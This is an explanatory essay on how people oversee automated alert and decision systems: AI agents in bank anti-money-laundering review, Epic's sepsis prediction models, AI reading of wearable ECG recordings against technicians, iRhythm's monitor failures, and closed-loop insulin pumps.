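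A bank that closes alerts unread is deliberately replacing approval control with settings control for those customers. A bank with too few analysts can do much the same by accident. If it keeps the original threshold but employs 25 analysts instead of 31, about 2,000 alerts go unread each month, and 12,000 are waiting after six months. Its written procedure still requires an analyst to review every alert. FinCEN suggests that banks watch for such backlogs, and cites systems that fail to capture large volumes or certain types of transactions as an example of a programme that is not working.

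### Control on paper at Starling Bank

Starling, a British online bank, grew from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023. In 2024 the FCA, the United Kingdom's financial regulator, fined it £28,959,426, largely over its sanctions screening. In sanctions screening, a task related to transaction monitoring, software compares customers with a list of people and organisations under financial sanctions and produces an alert for each possible match.

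Until early 2023, Starling's software compared customers with only part of the UK list, according to The Paypers' *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts* (2026). The system produced no alerts for names on the rest of the list, so staff would have missed those people even if they had reviewed every alert carefully.

The bank also had little chance of noticing the gap. According to *Recent FCA financial crime enforcement actions*, by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, the FCA found that Starling had no formal method for testing and calibrating the screening system, and no record that anyone had done so. It also found that managers received no information on the number of alerts or how it was changing. An afternoon's test with a few names from the full list would probably have exposed the fault.

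People at Starling also overrode a control that did not involve software. The bank agreed with the FCA in 2021 to stop taking on high-risk customers, but then opened around 55,000 accounts for such customers.

### AI agents that investigate

By October 2026 Starling had gone much further with automation, using an AI agent to investigate transaction-monitoring alerts. According to The Paypers, the agent gathers the evidence, documents its reasoning and issues a decision within 17 seconds. Starling has not disclosed how many alerts the agent handles or how many false alerts there were before. It also has not disclosed how far people review the agent's decisions, so the agent may be closing most alerts without an analyst, or staff may be checking every one.

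Closing alerts automatically is older than AI agents. The bank in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* was already testing it for its lowest-scoring alerts. Unlike a scoring model, an agent investigates the alert and records a reason for closing it that a reviewer can check. Flagright's co-founder told PYMNTS, in *AI Forensics Takes Aim at Compliance Gridlock*, that banks can let its agents close low-risk alerts on their own and clear a backlog within minutes. This is a vendor's description of its own product, and it does not show how many banks use it this way.

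Other banks and suppliers still leave the decision to an analyst. FIS, a US supplier of banking software, sells an agent, built on Anthropic's Claude models, that only makes recommendations. No case can close until an analyst confirms it, according to The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (2026). A senior officer at Germany's Commerzbank likewise says that "all judgments remain with our team" in a McKinsey report covered by The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*.

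The value of such a confirmation depends on how much time the analyst spends on it. Amalgamated Bank, which helped design the FIS agent, projects that the agent will cut the time for a first review by more than 90%. In the staffing example, a 30-minute review would take less than three minutes, and about three analysts could do the work of 31. Most of the saving may come from analysts no longer collecting documents by hand, which would leave them as much time to think as before. But because more than nine in ten alerts are false, automation bias is an obvious danger, and the bank could formally keep approval control while the agent made most of the decisions.

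US supervisors have mainly encouraged the use of AI. FinCEN said in its April 2026 proposal that banks which experiment responsibly with AI will not face a greater risk of enforcement solely for using it. According to FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026), its director would consider whether a bank uses tools such as AI that demonstrate an effective programme when weighing action against it. The Federal Reserve has since proposed changes to its own programme requirements, as Hare, Steelman and colleagues (2026) report in *Bank Regulatory News And Trends*.

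There is less guidance on how to check an agent. SR 26-2, the model guidance that also applies to fraud scores, excludes agentic AI, so a statistical model that ranks the alerts can fall under the guidance while the agent that closes them does not. The law firm Orrick notes in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) that when regulators issued SR 26-2, they also withdrew a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models and did not replace it. FinCEN has said that this kind of model guidance may be too burdensome and poorly suited to financial crime.

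FINRA, which oversees US brokers, names AI agents that act without human validation as a risk in its 2026 oversight report, according to *AI Agents in Bank Compliance*, a blog post by the software vendor Joinble.

Under FinCEN's proposal, a bank with a properly designed programme would generally face enforcement only for a "significant or systemic failure" to carry it out. If an analyst wrongly clears the market trader, a colleague might still judge the next trader differently. An AI agent that fails to recognise structuring could repeat the mistake for every such trader at the bank and write a well-worded explanation each time.

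## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

A hospital may have only hours to treat sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis contributes to about one in three deaths in US hospitals, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra et al., 2024). Early antibiotics and fluids improve the chance of survival. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry et al., 2026) cites research that links each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality.

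Sepsis is hard to recognise because its early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, also occur in milder illnesses. "We still miss a lot of patients with sepsis," says Tom Valley, an intensive care doctor, in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. Doctors can't simply give antibiotics to everyone with a fever, because needless antibiotics do harm.

### From the medical record to the bedside

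Sepsis alert systems use entries in a patient's record, such as pulse, temperature and blood results. Older systems applied fixed rules to these entries. At a hospital described in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, a warning popped up whenever a patient met at least two criteria for an inflammatory response and one for failing organs. A machine-learning system instead weighs many entries together.

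The Epic Sepsis Model is perhaps the most widely used machine learning model in health care, according to Dutta and colleagues. Epic Systems builds it into its records software, which serves 54% of US patients. The current version uses a patient's age, diagnoses, test results, medication and nursing assessments, among other things, to calculate a new score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes. A score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis.

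Each hospital chooses its own threshold. For the first version of the model, a committee at the University of Michigan's hospital set it at 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. When the woman's score reaches the threshold, a nurse or doctor gets an alert and has to decide whether she needs attention. They might order a blood culture to look for bacteria, or a lactate test, because high lactate can mean her organs are short of oxygen. If they suspect sepsis, they start antibiotics and fluids.

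The software orders none of this, so a sepsis alert is under approval control, and a patient can die if the staff do nothing. But hospital staff depend less on the software than anti-money-laundering analysts do. An analyst sees only the accounts that the software selects, while a nurse sees the woman several times a day and can call a doctor without an alert. In theory, the staff and the software check the woman separately.

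### The first Epic model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021).

Researchers measured how well the Epic sepsis model separated patients with sepsis from those without it, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The Epic model's AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision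 Support*.

At the hospital's threshold, the model raised alerts for 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, and all but 183 of those had received timely antibiotics anyway. There were therefore about 38 flagged patients for each one whose treatment the alert might have sped up.

Epic and the Michigan researchers disagreed partly because they defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which are imprecise about whether and when a patient became septic. Still, Michigan was not an isolated case. The meta-analysis of three studies, with more than 900,000 patients, found an average AUROC of 0.65, although results differed greatly between hospitals.

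Epic responded, in a statement reported by the health-care journalist Anuja Vaidya, that such studies mostly covered its first-generation models and that hospitals can adapt the current sepsis model to their own patients.

### Its successor in four health systems

Epic released that second version in 2022. It uses gradient boosted trees, one of the methods Visa describes for fraud scoring. Each hospital can train the model further on its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 health care organisations still had the original.

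In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits and stays in four US health systems. To compare the health systems fairly, they used the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases in each one.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
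| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value, per patient | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis criteria | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The second version did better than the first at every site, but the amount of work it created differed widely between sites, even when it caught the same share of cases. For every 10,000 patients, staff in Michigan would have to assess about 1,900 flagged patients to find 246 cases of sepsis, while MetroHealth's staff would have to assess about 500 to find 108.

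MetroHealth's model was the best at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it, but a smaller share of the patients it flagged had sepsis than in Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. The model probably detects sepsis more easily in people who arrive with it than in those who develop it after days on a ward, when they are already ill in other ways. At Emory, 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% in Michigan.

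A hospital can't simply copy another's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The people who control the settings therefore need results from their own hospital to choose a sensible threshold.

The researchers excluded some patients from the 60% figure. The model is unreliable in the first hour for anyone without a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test, so they left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the model caught only about 42% of cases there. Automation bias can do harm here too, because a nurse reassured by the absence of an alert could miss a case she would otherwise have noticed.

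In the last row of the table, every score above the threshold counts as a separate alert, so one patient can set off many. By that count, staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. Silencing a patient's alerts for eight hours after the first one considerably reduces their number but doesn't make them more accurate. Alarm fatigue is an obvious risk. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023.

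Whether an alert counts as correct also depends partly on what the staff did. Wong and colleagues used the Sepsis-3 definition, under which a patient has sepsis only if there are signs of organ damage and clinicians have ordered a culture and given antibiotics. A septic patient whom nobody treated therefore doesn't count as a case. An alert can also prompt the orders that later make it count as correct, much as a persuasive explanation can lead a money-laundering analyst to agree with the software. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when the new model replaced the old one.

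Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the second version at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system without showing clinicians the scores. The model's AUROC was 0.89, in line with the other results. At a threshold that caught 82% of cases, about 11% of flagged patients had sepsis. But the number of cases depended heavily on the definition of sepsis, with 5,832 among the 198,494 patient visits and stays under Sepsis-3 and 2,366 under the definition based on US hospital quality reporting.

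### How much the score owes to the doctor

When a doctor suspects that a patient with pneumonia has sepsis, the doctor orders a blood culture and perhaps antibiotics. These orders go into the patient's record, and the first version of Epic's sepsis model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. The patient's score could therefore rise because the doctor already suspected sepsis.

Kamran and colleagues tested how far this explained the model's results, using 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan. The AUROC was 0.87 when they used all the scores up to each patient's discharge, but 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. They then removed every score that came after a clinician first ordered a relevant test or treatment, and the AUROC fell to 0.47, no better than chance. In 85% of sepsis cases, the clinician's order came before the patient met the criteria.

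Some of this drop occurs because the record contains less information early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. To allow for this, the researchers built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a fall of 0.15 for the Epic model. Lack of data may therefore account for more than half of the Epic model's decline. The rest is probably due to its use of clinicians' orders.

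A second check is most useful when it catches what the first one misses. Suppose staff miss 20 of every 100 sepsis cases and the software misses 40. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 8. But if the software flags only patients whom staff already suspect, 20 cases still go undetected, and the alerts create work without finding any more cases. The software's sensitivity is 60% in both situations, so a hospital can't use that figure to tell them apart.

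The second version seems to depend less on what clinicians do. Wong and colleagues repeated their analysis using only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, and the AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. In the cases the model caught, its score crossed the threshold a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site. Dutta and colleagues found similar results for cultures and antibiotics, but when they removed scores that came after the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The second version still uses medication and procedures as inputs, so its score partly depends on clinicians' decisions.

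A warning that comes before the formal onset of sepsis may not be early by a clinician's standards, either. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would have started antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. They may have decided sooner than they would on a busy ward, but Emory's median warning of 1.9 hours looks short by comparison.

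### What changed when staff saw the alerts

Whether alerts help patients depends on more than their accuracy. In *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) tested whether alerts from the first Epic model helped patients in MetroHealth's emergency department between August and December 2019. They randomly assigned patients to two groups and analysed 598 of them. For 285 patients, staff saw a flag in the record and the department's pharmacist received a notice. For the other 313, the system silenced the alerts but recorded when they would have appeared, according to Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*.

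Patients in the alert group received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group. Over the next 28 days, the alert group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the other group. Use of antibiotics and fluids did not differ between the groups, so the faster treatment did not come from treating more people.

An extra 1.6 days is a surprisingly large gain from giving antibiotics 42 minutes earlier, if an hour's delay raises mortality by 4%. The pharmacists may have helped in other ways, or chance may have exaggerated the difference. The trial took place in one hospital. It tested the flag and the pharmacist's notice together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

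Differences between the two studies may explain how a model that did so badly in Michigan could help patients in Cleveland. Tarabichi told Contagion that the Michigan researchers had asked how the model performs, while his team asked whether a physician can do better with it. The patients also differed, since emergency departments see more sepsis that began outside the hospital. And an alert that only reflects a doctor's suspicion can still be useful if it reaches a pharmacist who wouldn't otherwise have known about the patient.

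Few similar trials exist. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies, only three of which measured effects on care or patients. One was a randomised trial in Thailand, in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under usual care.

A much larger study covered the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, or TREWS, which researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed with help from nurses and intensive care doctors. A clinician evaluates each alert and confirms it if sepsis seems likely. Over two years at five hospitals, the system caught 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated, a much better response than the 13% reported for the Epic model at one health system.

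When a clinician confirmed the alert promptly, the median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review that covers the study, reports on 6,877 patients with sepsis. After adjustment for other differences between the patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (18.7% lower in relative terms) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

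These figures do not show that confirming the alert saved lives, because nobody chose at random which alerts clinicians would confirm promptly. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* gives the example of an overwhelmed care team, which may be slow to confirm alerts and slow to do everything else. Suppose a quiet ward and a busy ward each have 1,000 patients with sepsis. Mortality is 12% on the quiet ward and 20% on the busy one, and confirming an alert has no effect on mortality.

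| | Confirmed promptly | Deaths | Not confirmed promptly | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet ward | 800 | 96 | 200 | 24 |
| Busy ward | 300 | 60 | 700 | 140 |
| Both | 1,100 | 156 (14.2%) | 900 | 164 (18.2%) |

Prompt confirmation now appears to cut mortality by four percentage points, although it has no effect. Comparing patients only with others on the same ward would remove this false effect. The TREWS researchers made similar adjustments where they could, but only for factors they had measured. A medical record may not show, for example, how many other emergencies the patient's nurse was handling that hour.

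The link between confirmed alerts and faster antibiotics has another weakness, because a doctor who is convinced that a patient has sepsis will both confirm the alert and order antibiotics, and might have ordered them just as quickly without it. The patients whose alerts went unconfirmed probably included more puzzling cases, which take longer to treat under any system. However, if clinicians confirmed alerts for the sickest patients first, the study would understate the benefit.

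MetroHealth's researchers avoided these problems by choosing at random which patients' alerts staff would see. Busy shifts and puzzling cases should therefore have been spread fairly evenly between the two groups. The researchers could not control what staff did after an alert, but they could still see what happened to patients when the alerts were switched on.

### When a doctor can check the reasons

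In US law, a clinician's ability to check a recommendation helps determine whether the software behind it is a medical device. In 2016 Congress excluded some software from that category, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the Food and Drug Administration's current guidance on which software qualifies. It must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
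2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

To meet the fourth criterion, a developer should state which information the software requires, describe in plain language how it was built and tested, and show the relevant facts about the patient, including what is unknown. These details could help doctors recognize when an alert reflects their own earlier suspicion. If the woman's score rose because her blood pressure fell, the doctor can check her blood pressure, but if it rose because the doctor had ordered antibiotics, the doctor can see that the alert adds little new information.

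However, an explanation is of limited use to someone who has no time to read it. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a presentation by the agency's staff, states that automation bias increases in urgent situations because users can't adequately consider other information. It gives the example of software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble, which the agency does not intend to regulate as a device. The agency still oversees the same software if it predicts trouble within the next 24 hours.

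The presentation also lists sepsis alarm software as a device, because the software gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a time-critical decision. Such software may need FDA clearance or approval before it goes on sale, even though a clinician makes every treatment decision.

The boundary is imprecise. *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA still has not defined "time critical". Wong and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use the Epic score to put patients on a watch list, and a developer might argue that such a list is less urgent than an alarm. The guidance is not binding, as the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) makes clear, but the law it interprets is binding.

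The fourth criterion also concerns what the developer intends clinicians to be able to do, and does not require evidence that they do it on a night shift with several alerts waiting. A hospital could check by recording how often staff open the explanation before responding to an alert, and how often they disagree with the alert after reading the explanation.

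## Wearable heart monitors and the technicians who check them

The technicians who check wearable heart monitors work only from the recording and the labels that software has put on it. They never meet the patient, whereas a nurse can examine a patient whom a sepsis alert has missed. Doctors order these monitors for people with palpitations, dizziness or unexplained fainting. An electrocardiogram (ECG) traces the heart's electrical activity, but a recording of a few seconds in the clinic will probably miss an irregular heart rhythm, or arrhythmia, that may occur for less than a minute in two weeks.

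### From the patch to the diagnosis

Suppose a man has fainted twice, and his doctor gives him a patch that records his heart for 14 days. A heart beats 80,000 to 100,000 times a day, so the recording will contain more than a million beats. Software labels the beats, a technician checks the labels and writes a report, and a physician uses the report to make a diagnosis.

The US company iRhythm has provided more than 12 million such reports. According to its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*), it runs the service from testing facilities with its own qualified technicians.

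In ordinary care the physician has approval control, since treatment waits for a diagnosis. But the physician mainly sees episodes selected by someone else, and an arrhythmia missing from the report may never be found. Sometimes the technician's check is the last one. *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)*, the protocol for a screening trial by an Oxford team, describes how iRhythm's software searched for 13 arrhythmias and technicians reviewed what it found. The Oxford team did not reread the traces and required no further test to confirm atrial fibrillation, although a patient's family doctor could order one.

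Some monitors also send episodes to a monitoring centre while the patient is still wearing them, so that staff can alert the physician. With iRhythm's Zio AT, the physician fills in a form stating which findings warrant immediate notice. In complaints that the FDA examined in 2022, the findings included:

- ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers
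- ventricular fibrillation, in which those chambers quiver and pump almost no blood
- complete heart block, in which signals from the upper chambers no longer reach the lower ones
- long pauses between beats
- atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter, which are irregular or very fast rhythms in the upper chambers.

Ventricular fibrillation can kill within minutes, while atrial fibrillation mainly raises the longer-term risk of a stroke. A doctor might therefore want a call at any hour about ventricular fibrillation but only a note the next morning about atrial fibrillation.

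### A model against 167 technicians

In *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*, Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues (2025) tested what would happen if software did the technician's job alone. They took a random sample of 14,606 patients whom US clinics had monitored for an average of 14 days between 2016 and 2019. As part of their normal work, 167 certified technicians had already analysed the recordings. A model called DeepRhythmAI, which had not been trained on these recordings, then labelled every beat again.

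The researchers could not have specialists reread 211,010 days of ECG, so they drew a sample. A program searched the recordings in random order and cut out 34-second strips where the model, the technician or both had found a particular arrhythmia. For each arrhythmia, it took at most one strip per patient from the model's findings and one from the technician's. It stopped at 500 strips for each critical arrhythmia and 250 for each milder one, or when it ran out of cases. These quotas provided enough examples of the rare arrhythmias, and the researchers later weighted the results to reflect how common each arrhythmia was among all the patients.

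This produced 5,235 usable strips, of which 2,236 were for critical arrhythmias. Seventeen panels of three doctors, mostly cardiologists, judged them. Each doctor labelled every beat without knowing why the program had chosen the strip, and the panel then settled any disagreements.

| Critical arrhythmia | Sensitivity, model | Sensitivity, technicians | Positive predictive value, model | Positive predictive value, technicians |
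|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation, 30 seconds or more | 99.1% | 90.5% | 82.3% | 88.9% |
| Other fast rhythm from above the lower chambers, 30 seconds or more | 97.3% | 62.9% | 70.6% | 65.8% |
| Pause of 3.5 seconds or more | 100% | 80.6% | 65.7% | 91.2% |
| Complete heart block | 96.4% | 52.6% | 51.2% | 76.3% |
| Ventricular tachycardia, 10 seconds or more | 98.0% | 64.4% | 27.2% | 67.7% |
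| Overall | 98.6% | 80.3% | 71.3% | 82.7% |

The technicians missed a critical arrhythmia in 44.3 of every 1,000 patients, while the model missed one in 3.2 of every 1,000. The technicians' miss rate was about 8 times the model's in recordings of one or two days, and about 18 times in recordings of eight days or more. Johnson and colleagues suggest time pressure and information overload as possible reasons. Both seem plausible for people who have to review a million beats.

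The model's worst result was its false reports of ventricular tachycardia. For every 1,000 patients, it correctly found this arrhythmia in about 7 and wrongly reported it in about 18, while the technicians correctly found it in about 5 and wrongly reported it in about 2. These false reports would matter most in a service that telephones physicians, because ventricular tachycardia can justify an urgent call.

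### What the technicians had to work with

The technicians used an older, FDA-approved program that compared the shapes of the beats with templates and marked possible arrhythmias. They checked every event it marked, reviewed the rest of the recording, and looked at the moments when patients had reported symptoms. They also had each patient's age, sex and reason for monitoring, which the model did not have.

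The study therefore compared a new program working alone with technicians using an older program. Technicians using DeepRhythmAI might have caught nearly as much as the model did alone and rejected many of its false findings before a physician saw them. Johnson and colleagues accept that technicians with different software might have had different results, but they did not test technicians with DeepRhythmAI. The results strongly support replacing the older program, but support for removing the technician is weaker because the study does not show what a technician would add to the better program.

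Medicalgorithmics, the Polish company that developed DeepRhythmAI, also makes the device that recorded the ECGs. It curated data and performed statistical analyses for the study, and it pays Johnson consulting fees. Two of its employees and one former employee wrote the program that selected the strips. According to the paper's acknowledgements, Johnson designed the study independently before receiving any fees, but its contributions list includes those three people as co-designers. No company employee sat on the steering committee. The panels did not know who had flagged a strip, so they could hardly favour the model, but this did not protect against mistakes in selecting the strips or analysing the results.

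### Arrhythmias that both could miss

The study counted an arrhythmia as missed only if either the model or the technician overlooked every episode in the recording and the other found at least one. If both overlooked every episode, no strip went to a panel and the study counted the patient as healthy.

Johnson and colleagues note that arrhythmias missed by both the model and the technicians would lower both sensitivities without changing which was higher. They would also shrink the gap. Suppose the two methods together found 1,000 critical arrhythmias, of which the model missed 14 and the technicians 197, in line with the published sensitivities. If both had missed another 100, the model's sensitivity would fall from 98.6% to 90% and the technicians' from 80.3% to 73%. The technicians would then have missed 2.6 times as many as the model instead of 14 times. I invented the figure of 100,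 and the true number could be much smaller, but both methods might easily miss an arrhythmia in a noisy or unusual trace.

To find these cases, specialists would have to read recordings that both methods had cleared, which would take a lot of work. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Johnson, Måneheim and colleagues (2025) put the panels' work at more than 1,500 hours, for strips totalling about 49 hours of ECG. At that pace, one doctor would need about 3,400 hours to label a single 14-day recording. Checking only for critical arrhythmias would be quicker and more practical, and even a few hundred recordings would give a rough estimate.

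### The exchange for a clinic

The model produced 12 false findings of critical arrhythmias per 1,000 patient-days, compared with 5 for the technicians. If a clinic monitored 1,000 patients for 14 days each, its physicians would have to reject 168 false findings from the model, compared with 70 from the technicians.

These rates come from a secondary analysis that did not count mistaking one critical arrhythmia for another as an error, since the physician would have seen the episode anyway. In that analysis, the model missed 2.3 patients per 1,000 and the technicians missed 39.4. With the model, the clinic would therefore find about 37 more patients with a critical arrhythmia, but physicians would have to reject two or three extra false findings for each. If rejecting a false finding takes three minutes, the extra work comes to about five hours. If a technician would have spent half an hour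 on each recording, the clinic saves 500 hours of technicians' time.

The true number of reviews is probably higher than 98, because that figure excludes false reports of milder arrhythmias. For example, when the model reported a partial heart block, it was right 42% of the time, compared with 78% for the technicians. The rates for critical arrhythmias are also uncertain, with the middle half of the values ranging from 6 to 74 for the model and from 2 to 153 for the technicians. The study counted diagnoses, so it can't show how many strokes or deaths the extra ones would prevent.

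Johnson and colleagues consider the model safe partly because it meets a standard from another field. Guidelines recommend that a blood test for ruling out heart attacks and similar events be right in 99% of its negative results and 70% of its positive ones. The model scored 99.9% and 71.3%. The technicians also met the standard, with 99.1% and 82.7%, even though they missed about a fifth of critical arrhythmias. A negative result is nearly always right, even from a mediocre reader, because most patients do not have any given arrhythmia.

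### Who still looks at the recording

DeepRhythmAI would replace the technician but not the physician, who would confirm or reject the episodes that the model selects. The researchers accepted more false positives because, they argue in the blog post, a cardiologist can correct a false finding, but nobody may ever discover a missed episode.

The physician therefore keeps approval control only over what the model reports. If the model finds nothing wrong with the man who fainted, no person will look through his two weeks of ECG. People control his result only through the model's settings, as with money-laundering alerts that a bank closes unread. A clinic could check the model by having people review a random sample of the recordings in which it found nothing wrong, as a bank can with its closed alerts.

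Because the study used old recordings, no patient's treatment depended on the model. Its results may also not carry over to other devices, including those that record one lead, or electrical view of the heart, instead of two. *A Deep Neural Network for Interpreting Wearable Electrocardiogram Data in Atrial Fibrillation* (Rantula, Lipponen and colleagues, 2026) reports a later study that used single-lead recordings and was prospective, meaning it followed patients from the start. It concerns a different network's accuracy on one arrhythmia, a narrower question than whether a clinic can do without technicians. In August 2025 the FDA cleared iRhythm's Zio monitor patch, but as a recording device, which does not settle who must read the recordings.

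### Alerts that iRhythm's monitor never sent

An accurate model can't help if its findings don't reach anyone. iRhythm's Zio AT could send only 100 patient-reported episodes and 500 device-detected episodes during the monitoring period. Once a patient reached either limit, the monitor sent no more episodes of that type, according to the recall notice in AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0183-2023*. The physician learned of later ones only from the final report.

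FDA's *Warning Letter* (2023) to iRhythm states that the company had known of complaints about this since at least 2019. Inspectors had counted 28 complaints about episodes that were serious enough to report to physicians, but that the limit had kept from them while the patients were wearing the monitor. One patient had 32 minutes of ventricular tachycardia and lost consciousness, and the report came a week later. Another died after ventricular tachycardia and ventricular fibrillation. That patient's physician had asked for immediate notice of such events but received it eight days later. The complaints included a second death, after complete heart block. The inspectors called the monitor a contributing factor in one of the deaths, although inspection findings are not the agency's final judgement.

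A limit of 500 episodes over 14 days averages about 36 a day, so patients with the most frequent arrhythmias would reach it first. A more sensitive algorithm could make this worse, because its false detections would also count towards the limit. Patients and physicians had little chance of noticing the problem. The labelling did not disclose the limit to physicians, and an alert on their reports did not explain what to do when a patient reached it. According to the patient's manual, the equipment makes no noise and does not flash when it is working normally. It behaved the same way when it had stopped sending detected episodes.

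In a separate fault, iRhythm's system collected ECGs from patients whose registration was incomplete, but nobody could read them. FDA inspectors found that the company had withheld some reports while it waited for billing or insurance details. Physicians had chosen which arrhythmias they wanted to hear about, and technicians were available to review them, but neither could act without access to the data.

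iRhythm replied that the transmission limit was part of the design and not a defect, and that Medicare's billing rules required the registration details. The FDA answered that patients were reaching the limit more often than the design intended. It had cleared the Zio AT for patients who did not need real-time monitoring, while iRhythm advertised "near real-time monitoring" for "high-risk patients". The letter also criticised the company for changing its detection algorithm in 2019 without seeking a new clearance, but the complaints about deaths concerned the transmission limit.

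iRhythm began a recall in September 2022 to warn doctors that monitoring could not start until registration was complete. In October 2024 it received clearance for the first of two sets of changes to the device, as Medical Device Network's *iRhythm secures 510(k) clearance for Zio device updates after FDA warning* reports. iRhythm now describes its services as typically being for patients whom doctors do not suspect of having life-threatening arrhythmias.

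When the FDA inspected iRhythm again in July 2024, it found that the company had no written method for calculating how many arrhythmias its algorithm caught. The company had agreed minimum levels with the agency in 2019, but it had no record of checking whether the algorithm met them in 2023. Technicians who review recordings may notice by chance that software has started to miss heart blocks, so a service without technicians would depend much more on calculating how many arrhythmias the software catches.

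## Insulin pumps that adjust their own dose

An automated insulin pump treats its wearer many times a day without the wearer approving each dose, whereas a heart monitor only reports what it finds. Most users have type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lets cells take glucose from the blood. Too little insulin can lead within a day or so to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. It also leaves glucose high, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over the years. Someone who has had too much insulin can only eat sugar and wait. Meanwhile, their glucose may fall low enough to cause confusion, loss of consciousness or, rarely, death.

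### One dosing cycle

A sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm on a phone or in the pump calculates a dose of insulin, and the pump delivers it. The pump gives a slow background supply, called basal insulin, and larger single doses, called boluses. The sensor then measures the effect and the cycle repeats, which is why engineers call the system a closed loop. The British app CamAPS FX updates the dose every 8 to 12 minutes, according to Close Concerns' *mylife and CamDiab introduce CamAPS Liberty fully closed-loop feature within CamAPS FX*.

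Suppose a teacher's glucose is 9.0 millimoles per litre (mmol/L) and rising. The usual target range is 3.9 to 10.0. From the trend and the insulin still active in her body, the algorithm predicts that she will reach 11.0. Her personal target is 6.0, and one unit of insulin lowers her glucose by about 2.5. In simplified form, the calculation is:

dose = (predicted glucose − target) ÷ fall per unit = (11.0 − 6.0) ÷ 2.5 = 2 units.

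Giving both units at once would be risky, because the sensor may be wrong or the rise may stop by itself. A cautious system might give half a unit, wait for the next reading and calculate again. It also has a maximum dose, and it reduces or stops the basal supply if it predicts that her glucose will fall too low. *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAPS, an open-source algorithm that people with diabetes developed for themselves, gives small boluses early while reducing the basal supply, so that the insulin starts working sooner.

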